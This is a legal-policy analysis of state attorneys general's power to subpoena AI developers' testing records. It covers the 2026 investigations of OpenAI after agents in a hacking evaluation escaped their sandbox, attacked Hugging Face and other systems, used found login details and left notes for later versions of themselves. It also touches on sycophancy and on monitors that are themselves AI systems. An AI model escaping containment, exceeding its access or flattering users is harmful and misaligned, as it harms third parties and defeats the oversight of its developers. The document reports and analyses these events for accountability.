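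In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that part of the regulation by a 5-4 vote. Justice Scalia wrote that supervising a corporation and enforcing the law against it are different powers, and that the act left states free to enforce the law by suing. An attorney general who sues has to survive a motion to dismiss, follow the rules of discovery and risk sanctions for a frivolous claim, and the judge can prevent "fishing expeditions".

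The Court upheld the injunction against subpoenas under New York's section 63(12), because the attorney general would issue them on his own authority, but it lifted the ban on suits. The other four justices would have kept both bans, so all nine agreed that New York could not use its subpoena power. Getting a judge to enforce the subpoena would probably not have helped, since Scalia counted inspection on demand as visitation "even if the process is mediated by a court".

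In *Morton Salt*, an agency's freedom to look for violations without accusing anyone was a reason to enforce its demand. The same freedom counted against the subpoena in *Cuomo*, a bank case, because it made the subpoena a form of supervision, which Congress had reserved to the federal government.

The banks' side also won before Spitzer had issued any subpoenas. The justices accepted that a court could block a request for information that carried an implied threat of unlawful action. Congress confirmed in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act that attorneys general may sue national banks. The Congressional Research Service (2011) said that states could not use administrative subpoenas after *Cuomo*.

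### How Congress could do the same for AI

*Cuomo* does not protect AI developers, because they have no federal charter and no federal agency has the exclusive right to inspect them. But Congress could create a similar arrangement. For example, a statute could allow only the Commerce Department to examine a frontier developer's testing records, while leaving states free to enforce their own laws in court.

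That change would leave state laws in place, but an attorney general would have to write a complaint without first seeing the company's internal test results. Spitzer at least had public loan data, which federal law requires lenders to report. For AI testing, an attorney general would depend on what developers publish, what employees reveal and which incidents become public.

California's suit against OpenAI shows that public information is sometimes enough to start with. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and some of the incidents were already public. But the complaint also relies on what OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Bonta's office about losing control of its agents. He might not have learned this under a rule like the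 one for banks.

Congress has once gone further and banned a type of state investigation. In 2006, after news reports that telephone companies had given customers' calling records to the National Security Agency, New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed the companies. The Justice Department sued to stop her. A federal judge at first declined to rule that federal law blocked such state investigations. In 2008 Congress passed a statute that forbids states to investigate a company's alleged help to intelligence agencies, require disclosures about it, or sue over it. The judge then ended the state investigations.

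### The executive order and the lawsuits

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order of December 11, 2025, complains of "50 different regulatory regimes". An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so this one mostly told federal officials to look for other ways of doing so:

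- The Justice Department was to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list onerous state laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
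- The FTC was to explain when federal law displaces state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs.

The order does not mention subpoenas from attorneys general or their general consumer protection powers. The FCC standard comes closest to covering testing records, but the commission regulates communications, and it is doubtful that Congress has given it authority over AI developers' safety reports. In July 2026, the administration proposed action against state laws that it said imposed ideology on AI. According to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), the main example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed.

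The lawsuits have also challenged particular AI laws. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the Justice Department backed xAI in August 2026 by filing a statement of interest, which gives the government's view in somebody else's case. xAI also sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. If xAI won both cases, California's section 11180 and New York's section 63(12) would be unaffected, but an attorney general could no longer use them to investigate violations of the laws the courts had struck down.

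The Justice Department formed a second AI task force in November 2026. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Unlike the first task force, which opposes state laws, it could be a federal counterpart to the state investigators.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress who want to displace state AI laws have repeatedly promised to preserve state consumer protection law. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said the moratorium would not block traditional consumer protection claims (Privacy Daily, 2025). Forty attorneys general still opposed it, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by a vote of 99 to 1.

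In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would have preserved generally applicable state laws and rules on how people use AI, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. After seven weeks of comments, they replaced the draft's frontier AI provisions with the FRONTIER Act, which they said would displace less state law (Capitol Releases).

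The House received that bill on July 23 and referred it to two committees. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft from Senate negotiators that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

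Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democrats' midterm victory will not end the differences among state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

### What a subpoena could reach under the FRONTIER Act

The exact wording of a federal AI preemption bill matters more than its sponsors' assurances. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) pointed out that Congress could promise to preserve consumer protection but make that promise meaningless by treating any investigation of a model's behavior as a forbidden state AI rule.

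Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the July text, would prohibit states from enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risks. Such transparency includes disclosing to a state the methods and results of tests for these risks.

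A developer could argue that a subpoena for those results is an order requiring exactly that disclosure. The attorney general would reply that companies have had to answer investigators for decades, so the obligation is neither new nor substantive. Section 9 also preserves "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, and section 11180 and the consumer protection laws fit that description. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports the state's reading. It describes the ban as aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill as examples.

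The state probably has the better argument if it is investigating deception. Its argument would be much weaker if it issued the subpoena only because it suspected a violation of SB 53, since it could no longer enforce the parts of that law that Congress had displaced.

The developer's best support in the text is a separate clause that preserves consumer protection laws governing the use of AI, but only if those laws impose no substantive obligations on developers regarding "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A judge might infer from this condition that Congress wanted states not to regulate testing. But the clause on generally applicable laws has no such condition, and an attorney general needs to rely on only one of the two clauses.

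Much testing would fall outside the ban. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as helping to make a weapon, committing a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping the developer's control. The ban would usually not cover tests of whether a chatbot flatters its users, encourages self-harm or reveals private data.

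If Congress displaced only AI-specific state laws, attorneys general would keep their consumer protection, securities and charity powers. Eight states used their consumer protection powers to sue OpenAI in their own courts on October 14, 2026, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while accelerating its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. The claim needs no AI statute because it is based on the difference between what the company told the public and what it did. Without state AI laws, however, states would lose the easier route of showing that a company had skipped a report or broken a safety commitment that those laws made binding.

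In return, the FRONTIER Act would let attorneys general opt in to receive developers' audit and incident reports and to sue over violations of the act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. At least under the July text's provisions on outside verification, a state suit would pause if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violations. The reports would be a poor substitute for a subpoena, because companies write them for regulators, while a subpoena can reach engineers' messages to one another.

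### Test results that the federal government holds

The federal government takes part in some of the most revealing tests of frontier models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, were made in 2024, when the center had a different name. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency has tested an Anthropic model in a classified setting.

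A subpoena to CAISI itself would almost certainly fail. Federal immunity prevents state judges from enforcing subpoenas against federal agencies, and under *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), a department head can forbid employees to hand over the department's records. The attorney general could file a public records request instead, but the Commerce Department could withhold a developer's confidential business information. The FRONTIER Act would also exempt outside verifiers' assessment reports from federal public records requests.

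The attorney general would do better to ask the developer for its own copy. If the copy is unclassified, the Commerce Department could object that it reveals the agency's internal deliberations, a privilege that belongs to the government. The developer could cite a confidentiality agreement with CAISI, but that would probably get it only a protective order. Banks have a stronger basis for refusing. The OCC rule at issue in *Cuomo* allowed courts to order production of a bank's records "other than non-public OCC information", and Congress could create a similar exception for CAISI's findings. Even then, the developer's own tests would remain its records, whether or not it had shown them to CAISI.

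Giving classified results to someone without a clearance and an official need to know can be a federal crime, so the developer would have to refuse and tell the government about the demand. The government could then invoke the state secrets privilege, which protects information whose disclosure would endanger national security. Under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), only the government can claim or waive that privilege, so a developer cannot use it to hide an embarrassing test. The head of the department concerned must claim it personally.

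A company also cannot make its own records secret by sending them to an agency afterward. The president's classification rules cover only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. The main exception is information about nuclear weapon design, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts even if a private company generated it. An attorney general who cannot see a classified test result might still learn when the test took place and whether the company released the model before receiving the result, if those facts are not themselves classified.

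### One federal investigator or many state ones

A single federal investigator makes the most sense for tests of dangerous capabilities. Federal agencies have staff with clearances and experts in weapons and computer security, which few state attorneys general can match. Each additional copy of a record that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards increases the risk of a leak. Developers also build one model for the whole country, so a settlement with one state can change the product for everyone.

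The White House's complaint about 50 different regimes is a weaker argument against investigations. State bans on deceptive business practices differ in their details, but a company can comply with all of them by telling the truth. Several offices may ask for the same records, but producing them costs less after the first request, as it did for Exxon.

*Cuomo* shows the danger of relying on one investigator. The banks' federal supervisor went to court to stop an inquiry into the banks it supervised. If only one office may look at a company's records and it decides not to, nobody else can find out whether that decision was right. This administration's stated aim is a "minimally burdensome" policy on AI, which gives the states some reason to doubt federal oversight. Still, many states want federal rules, and in September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate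 AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

A sensible division would leave weapons-related and classified results to federal officials and let the states investigate whether companies deceived their customers. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this division, but some records are relevant to both. For example, a log of a model escaping from its test environment is evidence about catastrophic risk and about whether the company's public safety claims were true. Section 9 does not mention subpoenas, so a judge would have to decide whether a state could demand the log.

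## The 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI

At least three state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI between June and September 2026. New York's office, acting for a group of states, was investigating how ChatGPT affects its users. Alabama and California wanted records of how OpenAI tests its models, because agents running on some of them had attacked another company during a test. In November, California sued OpenAI over its testing and accused it of obstructing the investigation.

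### New York's subpoena for a group of states

New York's attorney general sent the first subpoena on Friday, June 12, according to the Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026), listed the subpoena's topics as advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, activities involving minors and seniors, deep learning models, company policies and "model sycophancy".

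Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, put the number of states investigating OpenAI at 42, while the Associated Press (2026) wrote only of "several". New York and Colorado were among the leaders, according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

*OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from theinnovationattorney, a lawyer's newsletter, explains that state attorneys general have worked this way for decades. One office serves a single subpoena and the group shares the evidence, so the company negotiates only one set of requests. OpenAI would normally have to challenge the subpoena before a New York judge, under New York's rules.

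Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Of the reported topics, it leads most directly to testing records. OpenAI's advertisements are public, but only its internal files would show whether it measured sycophancy before releasing a model, what result it considered acceptable, and whether it tolerated flattery because flattered users came back more often. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model for being too sycophantic. It then acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not included a specific test for the problem, an omission that can matter to an investigator as much as a bad test result.

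New York's consumer protection law now covers unfair practices, so the state can ask about the harm a flattering chatbot did even if OpenAI never advertised the chatbot as candid.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and intended to "engage constructively" with them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The company also said it already had measures in place to protect its customers, the Associated Press reported. It did not announce that it would fight the subpoenas. Days earlier, OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to do so has to tell investors about serious legal risks, so a long public dispute with dozens of states would have been badly timed.

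Florida had already filed its own suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks.

### The Hugging Face attack and the letter from 15 states

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards removed. Agents running on those models got out of the test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it.

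On August 3, fifteen Republican attorneys general, including those of Alabama, Florida, Pennsylvania and Texas, wrote to Altman. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led the group and, in announcing the letter, accused OpenAI of downplaying the breach and being vague about it in public (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

In their letter, the attorneys general listed 11 categories of material that OpenAI should preserve. A letter can't compel a company to hand over anything, but they warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to "spoliation sanctions", the penalties a judge can impose in a lawsuit for destroying evidence. A company that routinely deletes old test logs would have to stop before anyone had subpoenaed them, and OpenAI's tests generate so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up, according to a news report quoted in the letter.

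The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI not punish employees for protected whistleblowing. They asked it to "immediately cease and desist" from internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking, until it showed that it could run them safely. They said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, but they had no court order and could not force it to stop the tests.

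If OpenAI stopped running hacking tests in response to that request, it would also know less about its models, as would an attorney general who later subpoenaed the results. These tests are one of the main ways a developer finds out whether a model is dangerous before releasing it.

### Alabama's 16 requests

Three weeks later, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall turned much of the letter into a legal demand. His chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, sent OpenAI's general counsel in San Francisco *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, which requires the recipient to produce documents. She cited section 8-19-9 of the Alabama Code, part of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Marshall announced the subpoena on August 24.

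| Subject | Requests | What Alabama wants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | The identity of every employee, officer and agent involved in the July incidents or the testing that led to them |
| The July incidents | 2, 3, 4, 7, 10 | All documents about the incidents and that testing, the computer systems and accounts involved, how OpenAI found out, all materials on the unreleased model, and the damage |
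| Safety measures | 5, 6 | A detailed description of the precautions OpenAI took in that testing, and all documents about them |
| Staff complaints | 8, 9 | The identity of everyone at OpenAI who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and all documents about those concerns |
| Other incidents | 11, 12, 13, 15 | Other cases in which a model used login details it had found, entered a system without permission or left notes for later versions of itself |
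| Evaluation policies and tests | 14, 16 | Policies and oversight for keeping evaluations safe, concerns that these were lacking, and all materials on current and past tests of advanced hacking |

OpenAI has to write some answers as well as hand over existing documents, because Alabama asks it to "identify" people and "describe in detail" its safety measures. The description of safety measures may be the most revealing part of the response, because the state can compare it with the documents. California's later suit depends largely on whether anyone was watching the agents. CyberScoop notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing.

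The most sensitive demand is probably request 7, for "all materials" relating to the unreleased model. It is not limited to tests or to July and, read literally, includes the model's training methods, its source code and perhaps its weights. Alabama asks only for documents "sufficient to ascertain" the damage caused by the incidents, so OpenAI could choose a few records that answer that question. Alabama's other document requests are for all documents or all materials.

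Requests 8 and 9 could give investigators witnesses who understand the testing and are willing to criticize it. But OpenAI would have to compile a list of its internal critics, some of whom may have complained in confidence, and give it to a government office with their contact details. Alabama had signed the letter asking OpenAI not to retaliate against whistleblowers, and the subpoena makes that protection more important.

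The definitions widen every request. "July 2026 Intrusion" covers the events that OpenAI and Hugging Face described in their reports, and also any other incident that month in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to a device, account or network. "Relating to" means relevant in any way. Each draft of a document counts as a separate document, and "and" and "or" are interchangeable "to render these Requests as broad as possible". "OpenAI" includes the nonprofit foundation, affiliated companies and individual board members. None of the 16 requests has a start date, so a complaint about a model test from years before the intrusion would be covered.

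Much of the wording comes from news reports and OpenAI's blog post about the attack, by way of the August letter. For example, OpenAI wrote that its models had found and used exposed login details on other services, and Alabama quoted that passage in a demand for all materials on such cases. Maura Healey had done the same in Massachusetts when she used Facebook's description of its app review to write a new CID. A company that explains an incident publicly helps investigators ask better questions, but saying nothing is also risky once the victim has published a report.

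The letter had asked OpenAI to preserve material on its internal reviews and public statements about the attack, but Alabama's subpoena leaves out that category. Although Request 2 would still cover most of this material, the omission is surprising in an investigation of deceptive practices. None of the 16 requests is specifically about what OpenAI told its customers, and none mentions Alabamians who use its products.

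Marshall wants to find out whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws because it could not or would not make its products safe (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The state could try to support this broad theory by comparing the company's public assurances with its testing records. It could also rely on the act's ban on unconscionable practices, which might cover reckless testing even without a false statement. Since OpenAI sells ChatGPT in Alabama, the state has a plausible claim to the records even though the company keeps them elsewhere.

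The instructions let OpenAI redact privileged passages only if it lists each one and explains the claim of privilege. Otherwise, "no portion of any Document shall be masked". The instructions make no exception for trade secrets or for technical details that would help someone repeat the attack, so OpenAI would have to negotiate those exceptions. It must also add new documents as it finds them and supply a sworn statement about its compliance.

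### California's subpoena of September 30

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He wanted more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Bonta later referred to "subpoenas," so his office apparently sent more than one.

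Bonta said developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He applied this to testing and development as well as to models in use. This matters because consumer protection cases usually concern a product somebody has bought or seen advertised, but nobody had bought the unreleased model, and the first people it harmed were not its users.

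By then the investigation covered more than a single attack. On the day Bonta served the subpoena, OpenAI disclosed that it had notified 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models, Duball reported. It notified organizations if a model had bypassed their security controls, may have made an online service less available or had otherwise harmed their websites or services. Reports had also linked its models to unauthorized access to government websites in Australia and the United States. OpenAI announced on September 25 that it was pausing training of its most capable models and ended the pause on October 1, the day after the subpoena, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), a partly AI-written account of the state's complaint.

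OpenAI also fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One had been OpenAI's contact with the outside groups METR and Redwood Research during reviews of the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson said the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

It isn't clear that the dismissals violated the promise the 15 states had asked for, which concerned protected whistleblowing. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own superiors, but it does not list outside evaluators. The dismissals could still help investigators, because former employees who worked on the reviews would know which logs, reports and messages exist. With that information, a state can write a narrower subpoena that is harder to resist.

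### What OpenAI gave California

Bonta sued OpenAI's foundation and its main company, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. He has given the only detailed public account of OpenAI's response to the subpoenas. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "thwarted" his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI sent "a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

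If that account is right, California received almost none of the records it would need to understand the tests. Messages to outsiders show how OpenAI explained the incidents, but not what its engineers wrote to one another, what its monitoring recorded or what its staff had planned. The production is also very small for an investigation of this kind; Exxon gave New York more than 1.4 million pages in about a year.

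California learned that more than 50 incidents had not been made public when OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) put the number the company had publicly disclosed at 28, while other press accounts of the complaint gave 27.

The count doesn't show how serious most of these incidents were. They could range from an agent briefly reaching a website to one taking part in an attack lasting days. The count also can't be compared directly with the 100 notices, because one incident may affect several organizations or none. Some of the known cases were serious, however. According to the complaint, agents attacked databases of widely used computer code and a foreign government's health records. In one case they gained administrator-level access to important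 systems inside OpenAI. An investigator would want the company's logs to find out whether the other incidents were similar.

OpenAI has replied that it published technical reports, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards, according to *California v. OpenAI*, a blog post by the compliance firm Digital Compliance Bureau. Those steps may answer some of the criticism of its conduct after the attack, but they don't replace a response to the subpoenas, because the company chose what to publish.

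The charge of obstruction is harder to judge. Bonta sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena, and large companies often need longer than that to search their files, review them for privilege and agree on confidentiality. Facebook took a year to answer its first California subpoena fully, by the state's own account. The few dozen documents OpenAI produced in the first seven weeks might be the start of a larger production. But lack of time would not explain a refusal to list all the known incidents, since OpenAI evidently knew enough to count them. The letters between the two sides' lawyers would probably show whether OpenAI was obstructing the investigation or needed more time.

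### Why California sued instead of enforcing the subpoena

California petitioned a court to enforce its subpoenas to Facebook and Amazon when it found their responses inadequate. Bonta could have done the same with OpenAI. According to Headwaters Wire, he alleges that the company "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena, which is roughly what the state would have to claim in a petition. But he seeks remedies for the testing itself, and the front of the complaint names the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. OpenAI's alleged failure to comply helps explain why he sued, but it would not by itself expose the company to a penalty, since no judge had ordered it to comply.

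The simplest explanation for the lawsuit is that a petition could have produced only records. Bonta describes the testing as a continuing threat to anyone with an internet-connected computer. In the lawsuit he can ask for an injunction that could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and an abatement order to remove the alleged nuisance. He also wants the company to give up money gained through the alleged violations and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

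The penalties may be small or very large, depending on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled, in which case the total could depend more on the number of ChatGPT users in the state than on the number of incidents.

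Bonta also had enough to write a complaint without OpenAI's internal records. A deception claim needs a public statement and a fact that contradicts it. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The attack was already public, and the company's admission about the 80 incidents suggested that the attack was not unique. Headwaters Wire reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its published safety policy. The Unfair Competition Law does not require him to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October had taken a similar approach.

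Still, the missing records weaken the complaint in places. Bonta makes his allegations "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but cannot yet prove from direct knowledge. For example, he alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. Ignoring and missing the signs are different degrees of fault, and internal messages could show whether employees saw the warnings and carried on or whether nobody was looking. The state also named 100 unidentified defendants, as is usual in California, so that it can add people or companies once it learns who they are.

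Now that it has sued, California can use discovery to get this evidence, and a judge can punish OpenAI for withholding evidence it should produce. But OpenAI can also demand evidence from the state, and it can ask the judge to dismiss the case before it has produced much. Whether the state can also keep using its investigative subpoenas is unsettled.

Speed is a less convincing explanation, because lawsuits can be even slower than the Facebook petition was, as Massachusetts has found with Exxon. But Bonta has two advantages that Healey lacked. He can ask early in the case for a temporary order on OpenAI's testing if he shows that the danger is continuing. California's anti-SLAPP law also exempts suits that the attorney general brings in the name of the people, so OpenAI can't use it to delay the case as Exxon tried to do in Massachusetts.

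The front of the complaint does not list SB 53, although that law requires developers like OpenAI to follow the safety frameworks they publish. SB 53 could still be part of the case because the Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" business practice, which lets the state sue over violations of other statutes. Relying on older and broader laws could protect most of the case if Congress displaced SB 53.

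### Demands to other developers

States are also investigating Meta. In November 2026, Montana Attorney General Austin Knudsen, who had signed the August letter, sent the company a CID on behalf of several states, with 30 days to respond. It concerns Muse, Meta's AI agent, which can manage a user's email, schedule and shopping. According to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*, Knudsen was responding to reports that Muse may read emails and texts without permission, build profiles of users' friends and relatives, and expose details such as bank balances through shared chat links.

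Knudsen asked how Muse collects data, profiles people who don't use it and checks the ages of minors. These questions are about privacy rather than containing a dangerous model, but Meta might have to use testing records to answer them. If Meta says that Muse reads messages only with permission, the obvious next question is whether its engineers tested that before release and what they found.

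## What attorneys general could compel about model testing

California's and New York's frontier AI laws require developers to create and publish some records of their testing. An attorney general who doubts the published records has a reason to ask for the internal ones behind them. No court has yet ruled on such a demand to a frontier developer, so any estimate of what a state could obtain must rely on cases about other businesses' records.

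### The records that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, shows that a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as the FRONTIER Act in Congress. It must also cover the use of outside evaluators, the decision to release a model, and models that get around oversight inside the company.

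When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years, so the original should still exist when an investigator asks for it.

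New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties. Governor Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Among other changes, the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), compares with SB 53 as follows:

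| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Safety framework | Published and reviewed yearly | The same, but it must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic |
| Report on releasing a model | Summaries of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement | The same |
| Risks from internal use | Summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months or on a schedule the office accepts |
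| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred |
| Redactions | Allowed for listed reasons; originals kept for five years | The same |
| Exempt from public records requests | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and safety employees' reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for certain safety employees | No provision |
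| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. A developer must report losing control of a model only if someone is hurt or killed, or if the harm is catastrophic. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

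OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety tests, but that exclusion applies only to deception. The clearer reason is that the attack caused no known deaths or injuries. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought the state was wrong to settle for a narrower law (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An attorney general investigating a similar case might find that no incident report exists.

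### Neither law contains a subpoena power

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and New York's attorney general can sue for penalties under the RAISE Act. But neither law gives the attorney general power to demand records, so an investigator has to use the general statutes, which are section 11180 in California and mainly section 63(12) in New York.

A developer could argue that the legislature meant its reporting rules to replace broader demands. Rocklite, a concrete block maker, made a similar argument about California's antitrust law and lost. Both AI laws also state that their duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies.

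California's lawmakers removed some stronger provisions from SB 53. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030 and let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, according to an Assembly committee's analysis. The decision not to let the attorney general write those rules has little bearing on an investigative power that all state departments have had for decades, though a company could cite the removed provisions as evidence that lawmakers wanted light oversight.

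An attorney general might also get the required reports from the agencies that receive them. In New York, the office that collects incident reports and internal-use summaries must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", but the clause allowing this does not mention internal-use summaries, so the attorney general may have to ask the developer for those. The exemptions from public records laws keep these documents from journalists and competitors but do not protect them from a subpoena.

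The RAISE Act's duties begin in January 2027, so New York's attorney general cannot yet investigate violations of the Act. After that date, tests run earlier could help show whether a company's new statement was misleading, just as Exxon's research from the 1970s and 1980s was relevant to its recent advertising.

### How a duty not to mislead makes test records relevant

Both laws prohibit a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. A statement does not violate these rules if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

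Suppose a transparency report states that testers found no sign that a model could escape from a secure environment. The state needs the test results to check that claim, and it needs to know what the people who approved the report had read and heard beforehand to judge whether the company published it in good faith. The good-faith exception protects honest companies, but it also makes drafts, warnings and internal messages relevant. A developer might object that it has not yet raised good faith as a defense, but a California appeals court rejected a similar objection from the companies in *Baldwin* about their ability to pay a penalty.

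A large developer also violates both laws if it fails to follow its own framework. To investigate such a failure, the state would want test plans, schedules and approvals. If the framework requires a certain test before every release and the company has no record of running it, the missing record is evidence of a violation.

The AI laws cover only catastrophic risk, so a state that wants test results on flattery or privacy has to rely on its consumer protection law. If a company has publicly promised that its tests are supervised, the state also has a reason to ask who watched each test and what they saw. In its suit against OpenAI, for example, the California Attorney General alleges that the company assured the public that its experimental tests took place under "strict control and with constant oversight".

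### Evaluation reports, logs and test environments

Final evaluation reports are probably the easiest testing records to obtain. Large developers have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and an investigator can check a summary only by reading the full report. The state could also ask for the last draft, to find out whether anyone softened a conclusion. The developer's best objection is that the report contains information that would help someone misuse the model, such as a way around its safeguards. That justifies keeping the report confidential, but it doesn't justify withholding it from the state. The two sides would probably agree to give the state the report under a confidentiality agreement and have the state's experts read the most dangerous passages at the company's offices.

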